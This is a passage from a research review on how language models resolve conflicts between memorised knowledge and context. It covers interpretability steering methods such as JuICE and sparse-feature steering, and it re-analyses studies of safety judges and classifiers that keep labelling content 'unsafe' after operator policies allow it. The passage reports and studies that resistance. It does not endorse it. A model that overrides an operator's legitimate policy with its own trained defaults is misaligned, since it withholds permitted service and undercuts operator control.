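In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked Google's small Gemma-2b model questions about capitals with no false information, with one false sentence, or with a coherent passage that supported the false answer. Zeroing the attention or feed-forward part of almost any layer made the memorised answer less probable when the prompt contained no false information, but more probable when it contained the coherent passage. Results were mixed for the single false sentence.

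Li and colleagues also ranked individual heads by how much switching them off raised the probability of the false answer after a single false sentence. The table shows the effect of switching off the top four under both kinds of conflict.

| Head | One false sentence: change in false answer | One false sentence: change in memorised answer | Coherent passage: change in false answer | Coherent passage: change in memorised answer |
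|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

The last two heads suppressed the false answer when it appeared in a single sentence but promoted it when it appeared in a coherent passage.

Switching off several heads together also gave odd results, even when switching off each one alone had helped. With the coherent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of only 0.03. Switching off the most effective head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens because each head's behaviour depends on its input, which earlier heads help produce. They call the underlying phenomenon superposition,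 meaning that one head can contribute to both memory and context.

They also analysed a toy model to show how such a head could arise. It has two layers with one head each, and it learns two tasks. In one it recalls a stored answer about a subject, and in the other it repeats whatever followed an earlier appearance of the current token. Under simplified conditions, ordinary training produces a second-layer head that does both. If a prompt allows both, the model gives the stored answer when

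$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ measure how strongly the head attends to the token it could copy and to the subject, respectively. $C_3$ and $C_4$ measure how strongly it converts each of these into an answer. Suppose $C_1 = 2$, $C_2 = 1$, $C_3 = 1$ and $C_4 = 3$. The two sides are then about 7.4 and 8.2, so the model recalls. If $C_1$ rises to 2.2, the left side becomes about 9.0 and the model copies. In the toy model, a slight change in attention can therefore reverse a single head's output.

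Li and colleagues designed a steering method, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), to deal with this:

1. Take a very small set of examples, usually four, covering different kinds of conflict. Scale each head's output up or down and record how the probability of the desired answer changes.
2. Discard every head that makes the desired answer less likely in any kind of conflict. Keep the best few of the rest, typically five, in one group to strengthen and another to weaken.
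3. Run the model normally on a new prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
4. Run it again on the same prompt, adding scaled copies of the saved outputs to those heads. The copies are positive for heads to strengthen and negative for heads to weaken.

The toy model shows why the second run matters. Removing its first-layer head turns the second-layer head into a pure memory head, so removing both at once also removes the memorised answer. JuICE instead subtracts what the heads contributed during an undisturbed run.

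The next table gives the percentage of correct memorised answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. PH3, the head-removal method of Jin and colleagues, uses the 200 examples it normally needs.

| Method | Gemma: no conflict | Gemma: false sentence | Gemma: coherent passage | Llama 2: no conflict | Llama 2: false sentence | Llama 2: coherent passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
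| Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuICE with one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

The coherent passages had eliminated almost all correct answers, but JuICE recovered nearly all the correct answers that each model could give without a conflict. The memorised answers must therefore have remained available inside the network. Li and colleagues chose the attention heads using only facts about capital cities, but the method also worked for facts about athletes, authors and companies.

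JuICE can also steer models toward the context. Across five datasets, it raised the average share of answers matching the context from 45% to 66% in Gemma and from 35% to 67% in Llama 2. The gains varied, and Llama 3 reached only 35% on passages with swapped names.

*Where Knowledge Collides* tests JuICE on a different kind of conflict, between two answers that a model learned in training. For each conflict, the study strengthened the 30 heads that most favored the model's less preferred answer. This switched 84% to 99% of answers about invented people, but only 48% to 78% of those about real subjects. To look for heads that mattered across many conflicts, the study also intervened on those that ranked highly in at least half of the cases. This switched less than 30% of answers about real subjects in every model. The result does not support the idea that a fixed set of heads resolves every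 conflict, although the search was fairly coarse and might have missed a shared mechanism.

### A knob for choosing the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a signal that determines which answer the model gives, rather than for heads that supply the answers. To find it, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow instructions about which source to use. Each of the 2,048 training examples combined a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. In testing, the model answered correctly under both instructions for about 95% of items.

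They then ran the same passage and question under opposite instructions, and copied attention outputs at the final token from one run into the other. Replacing the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But when they switched the model to the context, the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24. Layers 12 to 16 therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and later layers use that choice to bring in the answer.

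Next, they looked for this choice in a single direction. A direction is a vector $u$ of length 1, and $u \cdot h$ gives the position of the final token's vector $h$ along it. With the model's weights frozen, they trained $u$ so that exchanging only this position between two runs, just after layer 16, would exchange the answers. They could then delete the instruction from the prompt and set the position by hand:

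$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

They set $c$ to +6 for context and −6 for memory after comparing values on separate examples. If a vector's position is 2, setting it to −6 means adding $-8u$ and leaving everything else unchanged. For a prompt that falsely gives London as the capital of France, +6 should produce "London" and −6 should produce "Paris".

The trained model answered 83% of items correctly in both positions. The same direction also worked in the original instruction-following model, which had not had this training. That model scored 73% without examples, far more than with written instructions. In the base version of Llama 3.1, before post-training, the direction worked very well with ten examples in the prompt, but the model scored 0% without them. The direction worked relatively poorly in a base version trained separately on the task.

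Minder and colleagues found directions for Gemma 2 and Mistral by repeating the whole procedure on each. Each direction also worked in other versions of the same model, but each model family needed its own.

There is some evidence that models use this direction when they follow written instructions about which source to use. Model versions that followed these instructions better also had the two instructions further apart along the direction, with a correlation of 0.908. It is less clear that the direction explains ordinary failures, where the prompt names no source and the model ignores a document, because being able to force an outcome through a direction doesn't show that the direction normally causes it.

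Steering along this direction also works better when the context states the answer outright. If the question is $(5+1)/2$, a model follows the statement that $(5+1)/2 = 7$ more readily than the statement that $5+1 = 8$, which it must still divide by 2. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the direction affects instruction-following more generally.

### Steering with sparse features

A model's vectors mix many kinds of information, so changing one part can have unwanted effects elsewhere. Sparse autoencoders are additional networks that try to separate the mixture. They rewrite a vector $h$ as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

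$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature, $z_i$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. Most strengths are zero for any one input, and ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, used these features to control which source the model used. They first trained a simple classifier to tell from the final token's vector whether a passage contradicted the model's memory. Its accuracy peaked in the middle layers, which shows that information about the conflict is present there, but not that the model uses it.

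They then found features whose strengths differed depending on whether the model followed the passage or answered from memory. At run time, they added the features associated with one behavior and subtracted those associated with the other. On passages with swapped names, steering toward memory raised the share of memorized answers from 27% to 48% in Llama 3 8B and from 26% to 44% in Gemma 2 9B.

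Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) found that many of these features were unnecessary. In some layers of Gemma 2 9B, a single feature changed more answers than the full set. They recorded which features activated which others and kept the eight that many others fed into. When Gemma had ignored a passage with swapped names, these eight made it follow the passage 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the larger set. On a second dataset, the figures were 76% and 43%. On questions without a conflict, the larger set reduced Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 77%, while the smaller one reduced it only to 99%.

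The most effective features made later heads attend more to the answer in the passage. Steering with sparse features may therefore be another way to control the copying that Jin and colleagues traced to attention heads.

### Suppressing feed-forward layers

Weakening recall at its supposed source is another possible way to make a model follow a document. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, treat a feed-forward layer as a collection of stored vectors $v_j$, each with a strength $a_j$ that depends on the input:

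$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

In layers 20 to 29 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the share of strengths above zero was higher for answers that contradicted the document than for answers that agreed with it.

ParamMute switches off the eight feed-forward layers with the largest differences, then trains the model further to answer from documents. Huang and colleagues tested the two steps together and separately on questions where real evidence contradicted the model's memory. The table gives averages over six datasets.

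| Version | Matches the document | Matches memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Suppression only | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Suppression and training | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Suppressing feed-forward layers has a clear effect on its own but adds little to training. The results are also weak evidence that these layers play a special role. Huang and colleagues got only slightly worse results when they kept the training but suppressed attention instead, with 68.4% of answers matching the document and 6.8% matching memory.

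Suppression also made the model much less confident in the correct answer, even with the document available. Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, rose from 7 to 47, and further training then reduced it to below 2. Some of the layers that ParamMute suppresses evidently also help the model use documents.

### Copying is easier to induce than recall

Yu and colleagues found it harder to promote the memorised answer than the answer in the prompt. In *To Copy or Not to Copy* (January 2026), Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson compared promoting each kind of answer in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

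They placed false answers in two kinds of sentence. For a question about which continent contains Elkhorn Ridge, where the false answer was Dublin, one sentence discussed Dublin's gardening season and another put the ridge in Dublin. Across thousands of examples, they averaged the models' vectors at the false answer in each kind of sentence and took the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_{\text{relevant}}$$

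Adding $v$ should make a model treat the answer in the context as irrelevant and use its memory, while subtracting $v$ should make it copy the answer from the context.

Farahani and colleagues induced copying with a strength of 3 by changing the vector at the subject, the false answer or the final token, with little effect on fluency. Restoring recall required a strength of 30, made the output less fluent, and worked only at the false answer. The change there reduced later attention to the false answer and increased attention to the subject, after which the true answer became more probable. Changing the final token reduced copying but didn't restore the true answer, apparently because the change came too late.

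"Easier" here refers to the strength and position of the change, not the success rate. In Gemma2-2B, induced copying peaked at 34% on one dataset and restored recall peaked at 66%, although the two tests used different prompts. The instructions to copy an answer from the context if possible, and otherwise to use the model's own knowledge, may also have contributed to the asymmetry, but Yu and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in Pythia without them. Minder and colleagues used equal settings in the two directions, but on a signal they had found in a model trained to do both.

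If copying from context is generally easier to induce than recall from memory, a model that ignores the policy in its context is harder to explain.

### Early suppression and late competition

The studies disagree about where in the network the outcome is settled. Jin and colleagues find that memory and context compete in the late layers, and *Where Knowledge Collides* finds something similar for conflicts within memory. In that study, GPT-2 XL models became steadily more certain until around layer 40, where those that had learned two answers became less certain again. Minder and colleagues, however, find that the choice of source is already present by the middle of the network.

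Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, find an even earlier effect, in which attention to a false statement favors the context largely by weakening recall in later feed-forward layers. They gave models false statements, such as one placing the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo, followed by a question about the same subject. When they blocked attention from the subject's name in the question to the false statement, the models shifted strongly toward the memorized answer. Most of this shift disappeared when they kept the block but restored the feed-forward outputs at the name from a normal run.

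Gemma-3-12B gave a building's true country 83% of the time when the question showed a picture of the building, compared with 2% when the question named it. The network seems to identify the subject of a picture too late to suppress recall. When Paraselli and colleagues fed the picture's vectors from late layers into the first layer, the models' answers moved much closer to those they gave for names. But the larger Gemma-3-27B showed little difference between pictures and names, so this delay doesn't affect every model equally.

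Early suppression and late competition could both occur, because they involve different tokens. In the Poland prompt, the false sentence might weaken the recall of "Warsaw" at the word "Poland" in the question. Later heads might then bring whatever remains of that recall to the final token, along with "London". The suppression can't be complete, since JuICE can recover memorised answers after a coherent passage has almost eliminated them.

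The studies on feed-forward layers are harder to reconcile. Jin and colleagues found that the late layers hardly mattered in GPT-2 XL, but ParamMute gets its results by switching off eight middle-to-late layers in Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different models and measurements. The layers ParamMute switches off may also do something other than recall facts, since the method has only a weak advantage over suppressing attention.

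The evidence is more consistent about how models copy answers from the context. Jin et al., Farahani et al. and Zhang et al. used different methods, and all found that a model's use of the context depends on attention to the words of the answer in that context. These experiments mostly used open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Zhang et al. could not find suitable sparse autoencoders for models with 70 billion or more.

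They also mostly used answers that a model could copy, such as the name of a city. A policy against any mention of alcohol doesn't contain a verdict on the question "Which wine goes with lamb?" It may contain the words "safe" and "unsafe", but the model has to connect wine with alcohol before attending to either word can help.

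## The view that an ignored policy is a case of memory overriding context

If a judge labels the wine question "safe" under a policy that bans alcohol, it may have failed to connect wine with alcohol. It may also have made the connection and answered "safe" anyway, because training had made that label too likely for one line of policy to change. Alloula and colleagues argue that the second explanation accounts for most of the failures they observed. If so, a model that ignores a policy is failing in the same way as one that ignores a document in its context.

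### A prior over labels

The argument has three steps:

1. Training leaves a model with a strong expectation about which label belongs to which kind of content. Statisticians call such an expectation a prior.
2. A policy in the prompt acts as evidence for a different label, and the verdict depends on how the policy and the prior compare in strength.
3. Policies should therefore fail most often where the prior is strongest, much as documents fail more often on well-known subjects.

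Alloula and colleagues divide a judge's task into two parts:

$$f(x \mid s) = g(h(x), s)$$

The function $h$ maps a request $x$ to the sensitive category it belongs to, if any, and its severity. The function $g$ then applies the policy $s$ to that result. For example, $h$ should place the sentence "women have historically been discriminated against" under violence and hate, with low severity because it only gives information. Under an ordinary policy, $g$ should return "safe". $h$ depends on what a model knows about the words in a request, while $g$ is shaped by safety training. Alloula and colleagues locate the resistance to new policies in $g$.

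They compare $g$ to Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let $p$ be the probability of "unsafe" before the judge reads the policy, $p'$ the probability afterwards, and $w$ the strength with which the policy favors "safe". Then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1}{w}$$

Suppose an operator newly allows a subject that judges normally flag, and the policy favors "safe" by 9 to 1. If the prior for "unsafe" is 0.98, the policy lowers the odds from 49 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1, which leaves a probability of 0.845. If the prior is 0.5, the same policy lowers the probability to 0.10. These numbers are invented, and Alloula and colleagues don't estimate the prior or the policy's strength for their judges. Counting verdicts can hide the policy's effect, because a judge that always gives its most probable label would still answer "unsafe"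 at 0.845, just as it would without the policy. With the 0.98 prior, the verdict would change only if $w$ were greater than 49.

A policy defines the label, so it should settle the label outright instead of being weighed as evidence. If the policy says that information about self-harm is always safe on this service, and the judge has recognised the request as information about self-harm, the correct label is "safe" with probability 1. In the formula, $w$ is infinite, and any prior short of certainty should have no effect. Doubt about what the request means belongs in $h$. The Bayesian model may therefore describe how judges fail, but it doesn't justify the failure as strong background knowledge can justify doubting a document.

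Some evidence suggests that models weigh definitions instead of simply applying them. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, an instruction to use "letter" for "mouse" usually worked. But when an ordinary sentence about a mouse followed the instruction, the model went back to preferring "mouse". The same sentence had almost no effect without the redefinition.

### Thirteen judges and a rule about ball sports

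The judges Alloula and colleagues tested did about as well without a policy as with one, and when the policies were altered, they changed far fewer verdicts than they should have. Strong priors would produce both results, but so would a general inability to follow unusual instructions. The researchers therefore tried a rule unrelated to safety training, under which any mention of a ball sport is unsafe and everything else is safe.

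They tested it on 240 exchanges about ball sports, other sports, and unrelated subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges scored above 95%, and they also did well when the rule instead banned the other sports or all sports. The main exceptions were Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard, two of the three guardrail models in the study. Their developers had trained them specifically to recognise harmful content, which may have made their priors harder to shift.

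A harder version applied the ball-sports rule to 779 prompts in four languages. None mentioned sports, so all counted as safe, including 310 that broke the ordinary policy. Two Claude models and Cohere's small Tiny Aya got between 15% and 45% wrong. A judge that ignored the new rule and applied the ordinary policy perfectly would have got 40% wrong. The Claude models did not struggle with the sports exchanges, so they seem to have had trouble with the rule only when it required them to call harmful requests safe.

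Under the sports rule, however, most judges labelled all the prompts "safe". They presumably had the same priors about these requests as when they did not follow the altered safety policies, so the strength of the prior can't be the whole explanation. The sports rule is three lines long and names none of the usual sensitive categories, whereas the altered safety policies kept all five categories and changed how some of them counted. Naming the old categories might bring back the old verdicts, just as mentioning an old answer to a factual question brings back that answer. A partly altered policy may also be harder to apply than a completely new one.

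Alloula and colleagues then removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" from the prompt and had the judges sort requests into categories 1 and 2 under the same rules. If the prior is tied to those words, removing them should bring it close to 0.5, and the verdict should depend on the policy. The share of changed verdicts more than doubled but still fell short of what the new policies required.

More changes don't always mean more correct answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on safe and unsafe items, so guessing scores about 50%.

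| Material judged | Self-harm allowed, sexual content banned: "safe/unsafe" | Same policy: "1/2" | Every sensitive mention banned: "safe/unsafe" | Same policy: "1/2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in four languages | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| The same prompts with replies | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| English prompts with recent slang or events | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| The same prompts with replies | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |

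On the multilingual prompts, the judges scored 67.2% under the ordinary policy. The new labels restored all the accuracy the judges had lost under the policy that allowed self-harm and banned sexual content. Under the policy that banned every sensitive mention, the new labels barely helped, and accuracy dropped to chance when the judges also saw replies. The relabelled prompt was also clearer, because for most topics it stated what belonged in categories 1 and 2, whereas the safety prompt defined "unsafe" through a separate notion of severity. Some of the improvement may come from that layout rather than from the absence of the word "unsafe".

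Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between how readily judges use new information and how readily they adopt new policies. The two should correlate if ignored policies and ignored documents have a single cause. To test the use of new information, the researchers explained slang and events from after most of the models' training data ends. This raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06, and verdicts changed more often for prompts containing rare words. Judges that adapted to one altered policy also tended to adapt to the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.65. GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least.

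Alloula and colleagues explain this by saying that the two tests involve different priors, one about the meaning of a request and one about its label, which models probably learn at different stages of training. That preserves the Bayesian account but weakens the claim that both failures are the same. The evidence is limited because, with 13 judges, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant. The explanations also mostly filled gaps in the models' knowledge instead of contradicting it, so the comparison doesn't involve memory-context conflicts.

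### Whether confident judgements are harder to change

None of these tests measures how strong a prior is for a particular item. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) came closer by asking nine models how confident they were before giving them a definition. The models classified comments from five collections, each with its own definition of toxic, offensive or hateful speech. The first prompts gave only the concept's name, and later ones added the collection's definition, labelled examples, or both.

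The additions corrected 34.8% of the models' initial errors. The rate was 51.8% when a model had reported confidence between 60% and 70%, but 20.8% when it had reported more than 90%. A sequence of three prompts, ending with a request to reconsider, corrected 8.5% of the high-confidence errors. The argument predicts this pattern. However, an "error" means a disagreement with human annotators, who often disagree with each other about toxicity. If a confident model is right and the annotators are wrong, a definition shouldn't change its answer. Correction rates also stayed below 50% on a collection designed to reduce one known labelling bias, but that doesn't rule out other mistakes in the labels.

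Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then compared the explanation with each collection's definition. Among models judging the same collection, those whose explanation was closer to the definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. The correlation was 0.53 when the prompt contained both the definition and examples, so a model's own concept of toxicity still seemed to matter even when the prompt included the official one.

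The models didn't ignore definitions, though. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from another collection, narrow definitions made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and most broad ones made them flag too many. If the models combine a prior with evidence, a definition would change their verdicts on borderline comments but not their firm judgements, which could explain both findings. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the models used, so operators can't detect this kind of conflict by looking for uncertain verdicts.

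### Override success in both directions

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, set out to measure resistance only on cases where a policy conflicts with a model's default. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B 500 social media posts and 500 health claims, and asked whether a platform should remove or allow each one. The first prompt contained no policy, so the answers showed the default. The models then judged the same texts under a more permissive policy and a stricter one. On hate speech, for instance, the permissive policy removed only posts that dehumanise people because of a protected characteristic, while the stricter one removed anything offensive. The override success rate is

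$$\text{OSR} = \frac{\text{number of texts in } D \text{ on which the new policy changes the decision}}{\text{number of texts in } D}$$

where $D$ is the set of conflicting texts.

With the policy in the prompt, the reported rates of following it ranged from 10.2% to 80.0%. Llama followed the permissive health policy in 69.4% of cases but the stricter one in 10.2%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a model can be much harder to steer in one direction than in the other.

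The way they selected $D$ undermines many of these figures. For a permissive policy, $D$ contains every text the model originally removed, and for a stricter policy, every text it originally allowed. But a permissive policy still requires some removals, and a stricter policy still allows harmless texts. When a model correctly leaves such a decision unchanged, the measure counts it as resistance.

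The appendix lists the correct decision for each class of text under each policy and the success rate for each class, so a reader can recalculate the hate-speech results for only the posts whose decision should have changed.

| Hate-speech policy | Model | Reported success | Success where the decision should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More permissive | Llama | 50.9% | 69% (156 of 227) |
| More permissive | Mistral | 73.4% | 84% (222 of 265) |
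| Stricter | Llama | 48.0% | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Stricter | Mistral | 58.1% | 93% (13 of 14) |

The classes account for most of the apparent resistance to the stricter policy, though they are only a rough guide because annotators labelled the posts before these policies existed. Of the 127 posts that Llama had originally allowed, 99 were harmless and should have stayed up, so a model that followed the policy perfectly would have had a success rate of 22%.

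This also changes how to interpret the fine-tuning result. Barreto and colleagues fine-tuned each model on up to 1,500 examples labelled under the new policy, using LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Llama's success rate under the stricter hate-speech policy fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, which they describe as a paradoxical loss of control. But the fine-tuned model still removed 22 of the 28 posts it should have removed, and it wrongly removed only 5 harmless posts instead of 37. Its accuracy on the 127 posts rose from 68% to 91%. Mistral's success rate fell to 11.6%, but a model that made every decision correctly would have scored only 16%.

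Some resistance remains after the correction. Under the permissive hate-speech policy, Llama still removed 31% of the posts it should have restored. Under the stricter health policy, it removed only 17% of the false claims it had originally allowed and 16% of the partly false ones. Mistral removed 83% of the false claims and 64% of the partly false ones, but it also removed 63% of the true claims it had allowed, so it may just have become more likely to remove any claim. Fine-tuning raised Llama's overall removal rate under this policy from 10.2% to 45.2%, although Barreto and colleagues don't report how much of the increase came from removing true claims.

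Llama's resistance to the stricter health policy is the largest remaining effect, but it isn't clearly a failure to apply the policy. Deciding whether a health claim has mainstream support requires accurate information about mainstream medicine. If Llama has learned a false claim as true, it will allow the claim under either policy. In Alloula and colleagues' terms, the error would be in $h$ rather than $g$. The policy instructed the model to remove claims when in doubt, which should have caught uncertain cases, but not cases where the model was confidently wrong.

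Barreto and colleagues also report that models changed their decisions least on the clearest content, where the prior should be strongest. Under the permissive hate-speech policy, Llama changed 23% of its decisions on hateful posts, compared with 67% on offensive ones and 75% on harmless ones. But hateful posts were supposed to stay down under that policy, so the fair comparison is between offensive and harmless posts. The gap there is about 7 percentage points in both models, which is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the gap between hateful posts and the others.

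The confidence scores have a similar problem. Barreto and colleagues treat high confidence in an unchanged decision as a sign of firm resistance, but the highest average, 94.7%, was Mistral's under the stricter hate-speech policy, where 35 of the 36 unchanged decisions were correct.

Finally, they used TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example influenced a particular output, to test whether the fine-tuning examples had less influence on the texts where a model kept its decision. They report that the influence scores separated changed from unchanged decisions well in seven of eight conditions, with an AUC of at least 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation), but their table shows only six at that level. The other two are 0.749 for Llama under the stricter hate-speech policy and 0.462 for Mistral under the permissive health policy. Even the high scores are weak evidence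 about memory, because the method traced the influence of the fine-tuning examples, not of the original training. A fine-tuned model that had correctly learned to leave harmless posts alone might produce the same pattern.

### Redefinitions without moral content

If strong priors are the cause, models should also tend to ignore new definitions that have nothing to do with harm. This idea predates the research on safety judges. The π task in *Inverse Scaling* tested whether larger models are more confident in conventional meanings and therefore less able to set them aside. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea more widely with 11 kinds of task, each in a familiar and an altered version. In the altered versions, for example, models added numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, or evaluated programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead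 of 0.

GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse on the altered versions. To check whether the models had understood the change, Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full task. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so performance apparently depended on how familiar a base was. Giving the models sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. However, a model might add badly in base 9 either because it has had little practice or because it reverts to base 10, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

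These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested the older collection that includes the π task on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. Accuracy mostly stayed level or rose as the models reasoned longer.

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, looked for answers that used a term's standard meaning after the prompt had redefined it, which they call "semantic override". One prompt redefined $AB$, which normally means "A and B" in logic, as $A+B$, meaning "A or B", and asked for the simplest form of $AB + A'B$, where $A'$ means "not A". Under the new definition the expression is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro answered $B$, which is correct only under the standard meaning. This is a clear reversion, but only seven of the test's 30 questions involved redefinitions, and each model got one or two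 of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a point for rejecting the statement that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The statement could easily be read as a false claim about NAND gates, in which case correcting it was reasonable.

Numerical estimates measure a conflict between memory and context more precisely than answers marked right or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) asked eight models to estimate physical quantities in visual scenes, supplying a scale for each scene and multiplying it by factors from 0.01 to 100. A model that relied entirely on the supplied scale would change its answers in proportion. For four of the models, a tenfold increase in the scale typically raised the answer only about fivefold. A weighted average of logarithms would produce this result, with 70% of the weight on the supplied scale and 30% on the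 size the model expected. The expected size seemed to count for more when objects were easy to recognise. This is the closest match to the Bayesian picture in any of these studies, but the task is unrelated to safety.

Political scientists classify texts with codebooks, which define labels such as "rally" and "march", and have tested whether models use these definitions or rely on the label names. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, noticed that some correct answers could have come from the names alone, as when a model chose "peace" for a sentence about "peaceful negotiations". Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, attached each definition to a different label, so that the codebook and the labels' usual meanings led to different answers. On reports of US protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and gave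 the original label 56% of the time. On 200 of the same reports, the figures for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B were 25% and 57%.

These results fit the improvement Alloula and colleagues saw after replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers. In both cases, models seem to apply the familiar label's old meaning. But on Mishra and colleagues' other two collections, most of Mistral's answers matched neither the new definition nor the original label, so a strong prior doesn't explain them. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) also reports low scores after label names were swapped, with the caveat that parts of the prompt still used the old names.

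Mishra and colleagues also tested something close to a deliberately strengthened prior. They fine-tuned two models on texts with the original labels, then tested them again with the swapped definitions. The share of original labels rose in all six combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 29 percentage points. If the stronger prior were overriding the definitions, the models should also have followed the definitions less often. They did on the protest reports, but only by 3 to 4 points, and showed no clear decline elsewhere. The additional original labels mostly replaced answers that had matched neither the original label nor the swapped definition. However, the models had followed the swapped definitions so rarely before fine-tuning that this rate had little room to fall.

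Examples had much more influence than definitions. When the prompt included examples that kept the original labels, Mistral almost never followed the swapped definitions, with F1 scores of about 0.02. When the researchers relabelled the same examples to match the definitions, the scores rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. The context could therefore overcome the prior, although a written definition was often not enough.

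Newer models respond to definitions much more readily. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, gave Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 competing definitions from published research. Switching between definitions of "protest" changed 39% to 47% of the labels on average, compared with 6% to 12% when only the wording changed. One report described about a dozen people gathered outside a school. All three models counted this as a protest under a definition requiring at least three participants and excluded it under one requiring 50, citing that minimum. When a revised codebook stopped counting strikes, Gemma changed 264 labels from "include" to "exclude" and only 10 the other way.

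Changing the definition of hate speech changed only 3% to 5% of the labels. The texts were chosen at random, and the models labelled no more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition, so there were few labels to change. A strong prior could also explain the result. However, "terrorism" is a loaded word too, and competing definitions of it changed 22% to 41% of the labels, although Mamaev and colleagues had deliberately included borderline cases in that sample.

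Mamaev and colleagues' test was easier than Mishra and colleagues' in two ways. Its definitions revised a familiar concept instead of contradicting it, and its answer labels ("include", "exclude" and "indeterminate") have no fixed connection with protest or terrorism. An operator who bans any mention of alcohol and asks for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has neither advantage.

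## The view that models fail to read and carry out the rules

Most of Alloula and colleagues' judges applied the ball-sports rule correctly, but that rule was only three lines long. An operator's real policy may contain dozens of rules, with exceptions, conditions and defined terms, and several of them can apply to one message. A model could fail on such a policy by picking the wrong clause, missing an exception or losing track of how the rules combine, even if training had given it no view of the subject. The cleanest test therefore uses rules that a model can't have learned anything about.

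### Statutes made of nonsense words

In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) built such a test for the strongest GPT-3 model. They had started with questions about US tax law, on which GPT-3 scored 71% at best, but its memory of the law may have interfered. Without the statute in its prompt, GPT-3 described section 152(d)(2)(A) as covering brothers and sisters, but that paragraph covers children and their descendants.

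They then generated statutes from invented words. One statute defines a "rolang" as either a "soultratessly" or a "parkinse". Subsection (b) defines a soultratessly, and subsection (c) defines a parkinse as a "portle" or a "frestes". They told GPT-3 that Alexis is a portle and asked whether subsection (b) applies to her. GPT-3 incorrectly answered that it does.

GPT-3 scored 78% on statutes of this size, where guessing would score 50%. It scored between 66% and 70% when each term had three or four alternatives. Replacing the nonsense words with codes such as "s88" made little difference, and neither did replacing subsections with numbered sentences. In 2,204 of 2,272 errors, GPT-3 applied a provision that didn't apply.

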